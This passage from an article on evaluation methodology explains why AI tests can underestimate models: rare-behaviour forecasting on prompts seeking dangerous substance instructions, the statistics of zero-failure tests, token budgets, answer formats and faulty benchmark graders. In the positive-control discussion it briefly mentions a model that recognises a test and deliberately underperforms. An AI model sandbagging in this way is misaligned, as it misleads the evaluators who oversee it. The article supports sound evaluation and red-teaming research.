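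With 100,000 attempts, even a one-in-10,000 chance of guessing right yields about ten passes. A grader that wrongly accepts one answer in 10,000 has the same effect. A tester who reports very low success rates should therefore read the passing answers and run the same procedure on a system known to lack the ability.

### Forecasting from the most successful prompts

Later work used repeated sampling to forecast what happens when many people use the same model. A company may test a few hundred or thousand prompts before release, while users will send billions, some of which may be far more likely to produce a given behaviour than any prompt in the test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) therefore predicts how likely the behaviour is under the most effective of n prompts.

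The tester first estimates, for each test prompt, the probability p that one response shows the behaviour. As in PassUntil, this probability can be above zero even if every response in an ordinary test looks harmless. The tester then takes the ten highest probabilities and fits a straight line relating log(−log p) to the logarithm of the number of prompts. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, gives reasons to expect such a line among the highest values of many distributions.

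For example, suppose the best prompt in 100 works 0.001% of the time and the best in 1,000 works 0.03% of the time. The value of −log p, where p is the success rate, falls by 30% between the two. If it falls by another 30% with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the best prompt in 10,000 will work about 0.35% of the time, and the best in 100,000 about 1.9%.

Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, all now several generations old. From sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the success probability of the best prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve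 to all the prompts. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

The average forecast error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The method can give warning of a problem, but a low forecast is poor evidence that none will appear. The line is also fitted to only ten prompts, so a different test set can change it a lot.

The forecasts assume that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. That assumption fails if a determined attacker learns from failed attempts. For most experiments, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword. This takes less compute than sampling and grading whole answers, but it only approximates whether a user would get useful instructions.

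### When more attempts are not enough

Kaur showed in July 2026 that, below a certain rate, no affordable number of attempts makes a zero informative in a specific sense. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model produces a certain harmful output at rate p or at half that rate. After n attempts without such an output, the odds in favour of the higher rate change by a factor of

((1 − p) / (1 − p/2))^n.

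The closer this factor is to one, the less the tester has learned. Even halving the odds takes about 1.39/p attempts.

| Higher of the two rates | Attempts needed to halve its odds |
|---|---|
| 1% | 138 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 |

If the tester can run at most 100,000 attempts, a test without a single harmful output cannot halve the odds for rates below about 1.4 in 100,000, however varied the prompts are.

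The theorem assumes a fixed scoring rule, roughly independent attempts and a budget of 100,000 attempts. Changing any of these can move the boundary. A stricter judge that also counts borderline answers as harmful raises the rate, which may then exceed the boundary. Correlated attempts push the boundary up. The budget is a judgement about what is practical. At $168 per run, as in the AISI test, 100,000 attempts would cost about $17 million. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular danger lies below the boundary, because nobody has measured the relevant rates well.

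A result of zero is still somewhat informative below the boundary. A test with no harmful outputs in 100,000 independent attempts rules out rates above 3 in 100,000 at the usual 95% confidence level, but it does little to distinguish a rate of 1 in 100,000 from half that rate. Replacing the lower rate with zero, which means testing whether the model ever produces the output, only lowers the boundary from 1.4 to 0.7 in 100,000.

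A more effective remedy is a test that a capable model would rarely fail. In Kaur's illustration, a team of skilled testers gets a harmful output from 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptable ones. If this team fails to get a harmful output from a model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. The same reduction would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts at a rate of one in 1,000. A team that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones provides much less evidence, even though it succeeds against unsafe models just as often.

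To establish the 90% figure, testers need a *positive control*, a model already known to have the ability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests detect the ability in these models. A control can also overstate how well the test works, because the ability will be harder to detect in a model that recognises the test and deliberately underperforms.

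### At least one success and success every time

When testers make several attempts at each task, they can summarise the results in two opposite ways. *Pass@k* is the probability of at least one success in k attempts, and *pass^k* is the probability that all k succeed. If attempts at a task are independent and have the success rate p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

| Success rate | At least one success in ten | Ten successes in ten |
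|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | almost none |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 90% | almost 100% | 35% |
| 98% | almost 100% | 82% |

These formulas apply to a single task and can be badly wrong if p is an average over tasks of different difficulty. Bahrami and colleagues ran a system eight times on software repair tasks, and a single run solved about 68% of them. If every task had that success rate, the system would have solved practically all of them at least once and about 5% every time. It actually solved 82% at least once and 47% every time, because it solved many tasks consistently and never solved others.

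Humanity's First Exam, a set of 544 simple prompts from researchers at Google, has both a strict and a lenient score. The prompts form 136 families, each with one original question and three close variants. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, a family counts toward the strict score only if the model gives 16 correct answers, four to each prompt. It counts toward the lenient score if the model solves it at least once. The top five models all had lenient scores of 100%, but their strict scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4% and averaged 85.8%. Across the 18 models that Kelly and colleagues tested, the gap between the two scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

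The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 97.8% of prompts correctly on a single attempt. If its errors had been spread evenly across families, it would have given all 16 correct answers for only about 70% of them. It did so for 92.4%, so its errors came mostly from about ten families. A developer could therefore look for a specific weakness in those families.

The gap is probably smaller on ordinary easy questions, because when Kelly and colleagues wrote the original questions, they kept only those that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four attempts. The human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, less than any of the top five models, so the strict score doesn't measure how far models are from people. Models have improved since the researchers chose the questions in May and June 2026, and Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* describes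 significant progress over six months.

### Which measure suits which decision

Pass@k is the better measure when failures do little harm and someone can recognise a success. An attacker usually knows when a break-in has worked. With a 2% success rate and 100 independent attempts, the chance of getting in at least once is 87%, so evaluators who dismiss the 2% would miss a serious risk. A programmer who has reliable automatic tests can likewise generate several patches and keep one that passes.

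The value of k should match the number of attempts the user or attacker could really make. If the first failed break-in alerts the defenders, the attacker may have only one. If nobody can tell the right answer from the wrong ones, a high pass@k has little practical value. Guessing also inflates pass@k, since ten random guesses at a four-option question include the right answer 94% of the time.

For work that nobody will check, pass^k is more useful, with k set to the number of jobs the model has to get right. A model that processes invoices correctly 99% of the time has a 37% chance of getting 100 in a row right. If a person checks every invoice, the single-attempt success rate is enough to estimate how many will need correction.

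If a tester publishes the number of successes and attempts for each task, readers can estimate pass@k or pass^k, even when the number of attempts is not exactly k. For example, if five of six attempts at a task succeed, 5 of the 15 possible sets of four attempts contain no failure, so the estimate for pass^4 is 33%. All 15 sets contain at least one success, so the estimate for pass@4 is 100%.

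## Time and token limits

More attempts don't help if the tester stops every attempt before the model has finished. Testers limit the length of each attempt because long ones are expensive. The limit may be in hours, money, turns (single messages or actions by the model) or tokens. A *token budget* is the amount of text a model may read and produce in one attempt before the harness stops it. This budget can be many times larger than the model's context window.

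Models use up a token budget quickly because they usually reread the earlier conversation at every turn. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 250 turns on SWE-Bench Pro, a software benchmark, use about 16 million tokens, an average of 64,000 per turn.

### Why a cap removes the longest tasks

Suppose an attempt would succeed after T tokens, with T infinite if it would never succeed. With a budget of B tokens, the recorded success rate is

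S(B) = P(T ≤ B).

An attempt that needs 12 million tokens to succeed scores zero under a budget of 10 million, as does one that would never succeed. The tester learns only that the attempt did not succeed within the budget.

Time and token limits affect long tasks most. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) compares how long a task takes a skilled person with the fewest tokens any model needed to solve it, using 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of AISI's own cybersecurity tasks. The number of tokens grew as a power of the human time, with an exponent between about 0.7 and 1, so a task ten times as long needed roughly five to ten times as many tokens. If an hour-long task needs 1.5 million tokens and the exponent is 1, a harness with a cap of 2.5 million will cut off every task longer than 1 hour 40 minutes, however capable the model is.

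Individual tasks vary widely around this trend. AISI also gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week, but these rise faster than its own exponent implies. By that exponent, a 40-hour week would need at most 40 times as many tokens as an hour. The 32-step network attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, is a more reliable example. No model that AISI tested completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

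A short time limit can also hide what an agent can do. *AutoDataBench* (2026) tests agents that write training data for other models. An agent running Kimi K3 scored 0.184 on 24 tasks with 45 minutes per task, and 0.541 with 180 minutes. On the tasks drawn from Terminal-Bench, its score rose from 0.06 to 0.44. A tester who saw only the 0.06 might have concluded that the agent could hardly do the work.

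A generous limit makes no difference if the model stops early. PostTrainBench gives agents ten hours to train a small model, but joelbkr reports in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs*, a post by METR staff, that several agents stop after two to four hours on average. Longer runs on that benchmark tend to score higher, but this correlation may arise because better agents also work for longer.

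### Capability curves and plateaus

A *capability curve* shows a model's score at each budget. If the curve is still rising at the cap, the score is a lower bound on what the model could do with a larger budget. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), a joint study by AISI and the security company Irregular, found that success on AISI's tasks rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget. Each doubling therefore added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. On a logarithmic curve, that is about 5 points per doubling, so going from 25 million to 50 million tokens adds only as much as going from 2 million to 4 million.

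A *plateau* is a stretch of the curve where more budget adds little. McFadyen and colleagues measure the slope at the cap, B, as

g = (S(B) − S(B/2)) / log₁₀(2),

where S is in percentage points. They count the curve as having flattened if g is below 1, which means a gain of less than about 0.3 points from the final doubling.

Testers usually get the whole curve from one set of long runs by recording when each success came. METR (2026) notes that this matches separate runs at each budget only if the model works the same way whatever its budget. A model told it has 50 million tokens may spend the first million exploring, while one told it has only a million may try to answer right away. In that case, the curve understates the score at small budgets and overstates the gain from large ones. METR considers the size of this effect unclear.

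### Seven benchmarks with larger budgets

McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models released between May 2025 and March 2026. Each model made five attempts at every task with feedback on its answers and five without. The researchers also used existing results from two AISI cybersecurity tests, again with five attempts per task, which brought the total to 12 models and seven benchmarks. Only two models attempted all seven benchmarks.

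The main experiment used the same simple harness throughout, with three changes to the usual conditions. The model had a larger token budget and could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. When the conversation exceeded 130,000 tokens, the model also wrote a summary that replaced the earlier turns, so it could continue past its context window limit.

The table shows the average gain from raising each benchmark's usual budget to the larger one. Where usual budgets vary, the comparison starts from the highest one.

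| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain with feedback (points) | Gain without feedback (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 15.5 | 8.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.9 | 11.4 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software changes) | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
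| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The FrontierMath result is imprecise. It comes from only 12 problems, so the average gain was about one and a half problems, and it varied greatly between models.

The gains on the software benchmarks are small partly because the starting points were high. AISI reports that performance on both rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. Most of that improvement lies within the range of usual budgets, so a tester whose budget is near the bottom of that range would miss it. The 7.3 million tokens for TerminalBench correspond to its longest time limit, 3.3 hours, but the median limit is 15 minutes.

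On HealthBench, all six models stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI suggests that extra budget helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code, and helps little when feedback is weak or absent. This can't be the whole explanation, because the models improved without feedback on Humanity's Last Exam, where they had no tools either. McFadyen and colleagues also consider whether the models lack the medical knowledge or the grader misses further improvement.

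About six of the 71 tasks in AISI's narrow cyber suite (about 8%) took models at least 10 million tokens to solve, and some took up to 50 million. All ten models tested on the suite were still improving at the cap of 50 million tokens, by the researchers' definition. But each model made 355 attempts, so two successes in the second half of the token budget were enough to count as still improving.

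### Feedback and repeated submissions

Both larger budgets and feedback raised these scores. In the runs with feedback, the harness reported to the model whether each answer was correct (or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned), and the run ended at the first fully correct answer. The model could therefore try again after learning that an answer was wrong, unlike a student in an ordinary exam.

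In the runs without feedback, the model received only a neutral message after each submission that its answer had been saved. On Humanity's Last Exam, submissions after the first added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. On SWE-Bench Pro, they added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. On the other three benchmarks, feedback had no statistically significant effect on whether a model eventually succeeded. Feedback explains about half of the gain from a larger budget on Humanity's Last Exam but almost none of it on FrontierMath. The cybersecurity tests had no runs without feedback, so their results can't separate the effect of feedback from that of a larger budget.

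Even the runs without feedback were scored more generously than ordinary use would justify, because a run counted as a success if any of its submissions was correct. A model that submits 41, then 42, then 43 gets full credit if the answer is 42, although a user who took the final submission would get the wrong answer. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks, though not on SWE-Bench Pro. They fell particularly on HealthBench, where models often moved away from a good answer. A small pilot suggested that another model could often pick the right submission on some benchmarks, which would recover much of the loss.

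Models achieved most of the gain from resubmission well before the limit of 999 submissions. On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, they achieved 90% of it within three or four submissions. On Humanity's Last Exam this took 12 or 13, and on TerminalBench it took 5 with feedback and 14 without. The harness also ended a run if a judge model found at least three consecutive submissions equivalent. This rule ended more than 90% of the runs without feedback on every benchmark except TerminalBench. Some plateaus may therefore come from the rule, since a run that has ended cannot use more tokens.

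Resubmission also inflates scores when the grader is unreliable, because a run's score is the grade of its best submission, and choosing the best grade favours lucky errors. Compared with the consensus of two stronger judges, HealthBench's grader made errors with a standard deviation of 0.24, on a scale where full marks are 1. The errors averaged close to zero, and McFadyen and colleagues argue that they cancel out over many submissions. That is true of an average grade, but not of the best grade. If the errors were independent and normally distributed, the best of three equally good answers would score about 0.20 too high. The true bias is probably smaller, because a grader tends to make the same mistake on similar answers.

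Testers can also divide a budget between several shorter runs. On Humanity's Last Exam, one run with 5 million tokens succeeded 42% of the time, while ten runs that shared the same total succeeded at least once 61% of the time. On FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, the same division added only about 3 percentage points, because each run needed more tokens to make progress. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) reports that once an agent has summarised its context a few times, further tokens improve its results no faster than independent attempts would. Much of the gain from a very large budget may therefore come from more attempts.

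The value of feedback also depends on the token budget. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) describes a small experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4 attempted 15 hard coding tasks. With 1,000 tokens, independent answers solved 80% of the tasks, while revising one answer using feedback solved 58%. With 5,000 tokens, independent answers solved 78% and revision solved 93%.

### From a 2-hour horizon to 14 hours

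AISI also estimated how the token cap affects a model's time horizon, measured by how long tasks take skilled humans. At 80% success on its narrow cyber tasks, the leading models' horizon rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. Given AISI's exponent, a budget 20 times as large should have raised the horizon at least 20 times if tokens had been the only obstacle. It rose about 7 times, so the models were also failing for other reasons.

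The 14-hour figure is a rough estimate. AISI's longest narrow cyber task takes 12 hours, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, so the figure is extrapolated if the suite has not changed. The 2-hour figure is hard to reconcile with earlier results. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported success rates near 100% for Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on the suite's longest tasks, even with 2.5 million tokens. A change in the tasks or fitting method might explain the difference.

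With the larger budget, AISI's fitted trend for models released over the past year was also about 60% steeper, because the extra tokens multiplied newer models' horizons by a larger factor. Multiplying every model's horizon by the same factor would have raised the trend without making it steeper. For example, suppose a larger budget raises an older model's horizon from 15 to 30 minutes and a newer model's from 2 to 14 hours. The newer model's horizon is then 8 times the older one's with the small budget and 28 times with the large one. Those ratios equal 3 and 4.8 doublings over the same period, so the trend is 60% steeper with the large budget.

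The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives the corresponding doubling times as 40 to 50 days with 50 million tokens and 67 to 91 days with 2.5 million. In February 2026, AISI had used models released since late 2024 to estimate a doubling time of 4.7 months, also with 2.5 million tokens. The choice of models and period therefore changed the estimate about as much as the token budget did.

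The evidence that newer models gain more from extra tokens is less clear in other fields. In McFadyen and colleagues' data, the gain per tenfold increase in tokens was clearly larger for newer models on the cyber tasks, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, but had little relationship to release date on the other three benchmarks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that the largest useful budget has grown over time, but that the gain per token has followed no consistent trend.

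A separate cybersecurity study by Lyptus Research is consistent with AISI's horizon results. The best models had a 50% horizon of about three hours with 2 million tokens, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. A summary page, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the researchers reran its failures with 10 million tokens. Rerunning them with the original budget would probably have produced some of this rise, because the model got a second attempt at the tasks it had failed and the researchers did not retest its successes.

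### Which budget is realistic

A suitable budget depends on who would use the model and for what. A single submission with a small budget is realistic for someone who asks a medical question and reads one reply. A software company can let a model run its tests and revise its code many times, so feedback and a large budget are realistic if the tests are good. Large budgets are also realistic for attackers, since AISI's cyber runs with a cap of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. A cap of 2.5 million tokens is useful for comparing models under equal conditions, but the results are little evidence of what such an attacker could do.

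In their post on benchmark budgets, METR staff suggest letting a model continue until its score plateaus or, if cost matters, until it has cost more than paying a person to do the task. The second limit can be very high. McFadyen and colleagues list a cost cap of about $80 for a run of the 32-step attack, far less than 20 hours of an expert's time would cost.

Irregular proposes *cost per success*, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. Suppose runs with small, medium and large budgets cost $2, $10 and $40 each and succeed 1%, 10% and 16% of the time. The costs per success are $200, $100 and $250. The medium budget is best for someone who wants many successes cheaply. The large budget still reveals more about what the model can do, which matters if a single success would be valuable or dangerous.

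AISI is working on a *minimum informative budget*, a budget large enough that a failure is evidence about what the model can do. The idea is to check whether the range of tasks a model can solve has stopped growing as the budget increases. A tester might double the budget and see whether the model solves any new tasks.

This check can fail when the budget is much too small. On the 32-step attack, a tester who tried 10 million and then 20 million tokens would have seen no completions with either budget and might have concluded that the models had plateaued at zero. Testers can reduce this risk by basing the first budget on how long the task takes a human, and by recording completed steps as well as full completions. They also have to repeat the check for each new model. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models plateaued early, while most of the later ones continued to improve.

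When each run has a large budget, testers can afford fewer runs. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces a program that stops repeating tasks once the estimated score is precise or stable enough. In trials on public benchmarks, it saved 57% to 97% of the planned runs without affecting the estimates. It requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%, so that it does not stop just before a rare success. The savings would be smaller for an evaluation that planned only five runs per task.

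Many testers do not publish their limits, although doing so takes almost no effort. Of 61 sources that McFadyen and colleagues checked, 69% gave no token budget, 77% gave no time limit and 46% did not say how many answers a model could submit. Without this information, readers cannot tell whether a model scored low because it lacked the ability or because it reached a limit.

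## Instructions, answer formats and faulty graders

A larger budget doesn't help a model that finds the right answer but writes it in a form the grader can't read. Every test requires some skills besides the one it is meant to measure. Developmental psychologists call these *auxiliary demands*, or task demands. For example, infants of six to nine months can look towards an object when they hear its name, but they can't yet talk, so they would score zero on a vocabulary test that required speech.

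*Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) distinguishes auxiliary demands from difficulty. For example, using larger numbers makes an arithmetic test more difficult, while presenting the same sums as word problems adds the auxiliary demand of reading. Removing that demand makes the test a purer measure of arithmetic, though it doesn't necessarily make the test easier.

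### Asking a model or reading its probabilities

A tester can check whether a model has learned a rule of grammar by asking it a question or by reading the probabilities it gives to words. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compared the two methods on six models from the Flan-T5 and GPT-3 families. Given the words "The keys to the cabinet", a model that has learned subject-verb agreement should give "are" a higher probability than "is". If the tester instead puts those words in a question about which word is likely to come next, the model must also understand the question and report a judgement.

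Reading the model's probabilities generally gave results as good as or better than asking it questions. Hu and Levy concluded that a wrong answer to such a question is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks the rule. Linguists had already relied on questions alone to make strong published claims about what models did not understand.

Hu and Frank then tested whether auxiliary demands affect weak models more than strong ones. They used 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and also compared writing an answer with choosing from a list. On analogies, word prediction and grammar, the gap between the more and less demanding methods shrank significantly as models grew. It did not on the fourth kind of task, a set of trick problems with a tempting wrong answer. When they tested one model at ten points during its training, the less demanding methods also revealed ability earlier.

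A demanding test can therefore underestimate the weakest models the most and make an ability seem to appear later than it did. Guessing may explain part of the result for analogies, since a model that knows nothing can pick the right option from a list by guessing but will hardly ever write it. Guessing can't explain the result for grammar, because both methods offered two choices in that test.

These models are now old, and results from newer ones are more mixed. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, tested 17 recent open models on sentences whose meaning depends on emphasis. If the question is "Who did Phil give a book to?", "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" fits and "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" does not. Every model's probabilities showed some grasp of this, but the small models did badly when Pasternak asked them directly.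 Three of the larger models, all from Google's Gemma 4 family, did much better when they could compare the two sentences and choose.

Pasternak's explanation is that models seldom use capitals for emphasis unprompted, so they give both versions a low probability and the comparison becomes noisy. Replacing the capitals with invented symbols, which models would be even less likely to write, reduced accuracy more when comparing probabilities than when asking the model to choose directly. Comparing probabilities therefore has its own auxiliary demand. A tester looking for weak ability should try both methods where possible and count above-chance accuracy on either as evidence of the ability.

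### Answers in a required format

Many tests require answers in a fixed format that other programs can read, such as JSON or XML. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) gave ten models problems in mathematics, science and logic, with and without a required format. Qwen3-8B averaged 62.5% accuracy when it could answer freely. Its accuracy fell by 6.6 percentage points when the prompt asked for a format, and by 8.7 when software also blocked any token that would break the format. All six open-weight models lost some accuracy on average.

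Three newer commercial models scored no lower on average when the prompt only asked for a format. But GPT-5.4 nano scored 88.9% on mathematics when it answered freely and 59.4 points lower when software forced it to use XML.

Researchers disagree about the source of the loss. Lee and colleagues attribute most of it to the request, but *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) attributes it mainly to enforcement, which lowered the score of Llama-3.1-8B by 25.3 points and that of Qwen3-8B by only 1.2. The effect evidently depends on the model, so a tester has to measure it for each model tested. An early score of 27.2% for Qwen in the same work resulted instead from a limit that cut off the model's reasoning.

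Some of the apparent loss can come from the software that extracts the answers. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier dispute in which Kurt blamed prompt design and answer extraction for a loss that Tam and colleagues had reported. In mathematics, Lee and colleagues also found that their software kept missing correct answers inside the markup. The measured loss shrank when they switched to a model as grader.

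They found that the most effective remedy was to let the model solve the problem freely and then put the answer into the required format. This recovered most of the lost accuracy but required a second request to the model or a longer response.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In 2025, a group at Apple reported that leading models failed completely on puzzles above a certain size. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested *reasoning models*, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. They used four puzzles:

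- In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one.
- In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a row have to swap sides.
- In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

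The model had to list every move. A simulator replayed the list, and the attempt passed only if every move was legal and the last one reached the goal. Shojaee and colleagues ran each model 25 times at each size, with up to 64,000 tokens per run, and analysed only runs that followed the answer format. As the puzzles grew, accuracy fell to zero. Near that point the models also began writing less reasoning, although they usually had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

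Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the test in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that Claude Opus largely wrote. Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves. At Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, a full list of moves for 12 disks fits within 64,000 tokens, but the list for 13 does not. In another person's replication, a model stopped listing moves early "to avoid making this too long".

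Lawsen also pointed out that some River Crossing puzzles had no solution. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a boat that holds k people can bring n pairs across only if k is at least 4 or n is at most 2k − 1. A boat that holds three can therefore bring at most five pairs across, but Shojaee and colleagues also tested puzzles with six or more pairs and scored every attempt at them as a failure.

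Lawsen asked four models for a program that would solve Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, to test whether they knew the method without requiring them to write out every move. The models wrote such programs with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens each, while a full list of moves would have taken about 328,000. Lawsen acknowledges running too few trials for a firm statistical result, and corrected an earlier version of the argument about output length.

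In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with more than five pairs, but models still failed at smaller sizes. Accuracy on Tower of Hanoi began to collapse at seven or eight disks, where the list of moves takes only 1,270 to 2,550 tokens. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255. Most models failed River Crossing starting at three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

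Lawsen concedes that the collapse came well before the token limit and suggests that the models chose to stop early. That may explain some runs, but it doesn't explain illegal moves. In one case from *BeyondBench* (2025), the small model Qwen3-4B made an illegal move at step 23 of a 127-move puzzle, continued, and declared the puzzle solved at step 63.

Requiring a flawless list may also have made the decline look more sudden than it was. DeepSeek-R1 solved the eight-disk puzzle in 18.2% of its runs. If its chance of getting a move right was the same at every move, that chance was about 99.33%. The table shows how often it would solve puzzles of other sizes at this rate.

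| Disks | Moves required | Tokens for the list | Chance of a flawless list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 81% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 43% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 18% |
| 9 | 511 | 5,110 | 3% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.1% |

With four more disks, a model with a constant error rate per move would go from usually solving the puzzle to almost never solving it. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with 10 disks and failed before move 50 with 12, so a constant error rate doesn't fully explain the failures. Random token sampling doesn't explain the errors either, because DeepSeek-R1 did worse on eight disks when Shojaee and colleagues turned the randomness off.

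They also put the solution method in the prompt for Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, and the models still failed at about the same sizes. This suggests the models had trouble carrying out the steps. *LEAD* (2026) uses a version of the test in which the model writes down the position after every move, so a tester can tell whether the model chose a wrong move or lost track of the disks.

Even after the criticism, the evidence still shows that the reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out a few hundred dependent steps in text, and that most could not solve a small River Crossing puzzle. It does not show that they failed to understand Tower of Hanoi. Shojaee and colleagues fairly object that Lawsen's test may not measure reasoning, because programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data and writing one may only require memory. Still, a user who needs the puzzle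 solved can run the program. The list of moves is more informative for someone who needs a model to follow a long procedure without tools.

### Tests that reject correct work

A model can follow the instructions, answer in the right format and still fail because the grader is wrong. OpenAI tried to prevent this in SWE-bench Verified, a software repair benchmark, by having three experts review each of 1,699 candidate problems and keeping 500. Its later audit, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), found many faults in the problems it had kept.

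The audit covered 138 problems, which OpenAI chose because its model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in the tests or the problem description of 59.4%, or about 82 problems. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required specific implementation details. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that was not in the problem description, so correct fixes that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests also required fixes for two other faults.

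The 59.4% figure applies only to the 138 problems that OpenAI audited. The 82 faulty problems it found are 16% of the benchmark's 500. Faults that make a problem nearly impossible should be rarer among the other 362, since o3 solved those consistently.

These faults make repeated failure weaker evidence that a system has reached a real limit, because a test that demands an unmentioned function name rejects correct repairs every time. Bahrami and colleagues' system failed 92 of the 500 problems in all eight of its runs. Some of those 92, though not necessarily all, are probably among the problems that OpenAI found faulty.

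OpenAI at first recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after its second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks, and only those received a closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the 731), and human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. This covers the whole public set, but it would miss any broken tasks that the filter didn't flag. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a separate audit of the full set, found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

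Broken tasks can also make models' abilities appear to plateau. McFadyen and colleagues found that models gained only 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro when given more than the highest usual token budget. Some of the remaining failures may have been on tasks that models could not solve with any budget.

Short answers cause similar trouble, because a grader may not recognise that two differently written answers are equivalent. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automatic graders used in training, reports that rule-based graders rejected 7% to 14% of correct answers in mathematics and 42% to 65% in general science. In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct. Using a model as the grader can help. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that a grader based on Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed almost perfectly with human graders on short answers to olympiad problems. The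 alternative is to accept only questions with numerical answers or similarly simple ones, as the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath does, but this limits what a test can cover.

Testers easily mistake these faults for failures of the model. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 defects in its own graders, 24 of which rejected correct work, and in all but one case the model was blamed first. The paper recommends inspecting the test if several independently written solutions agree with each other but not with the expected answer, before counting them as failures.

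### Graders that pass wrong work

Weak graders make the opposite error and accept incomplete work. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, "low-coverage tests", which can pass an incomplete repair, was the human reviewers' most common choice of main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. The supervised agents put the share at 4.1%. Some broken tasks can still be passed. The best model passed 80.3% of the 731 tasks, so if 249 were broken, it must have passed at least 105 of those.

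A model can also pass a faulty test from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from the software's release notes. Every leading model that OpenAI examined could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Strict tests can therefore make a model that has seen the solutions look more capable than an equally good one that hasn't.

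False passes distort low scores most. If a model's true success rate is s, and the grader accepts a share r of correct answers and a share f of wrong ones, the recorded rate is

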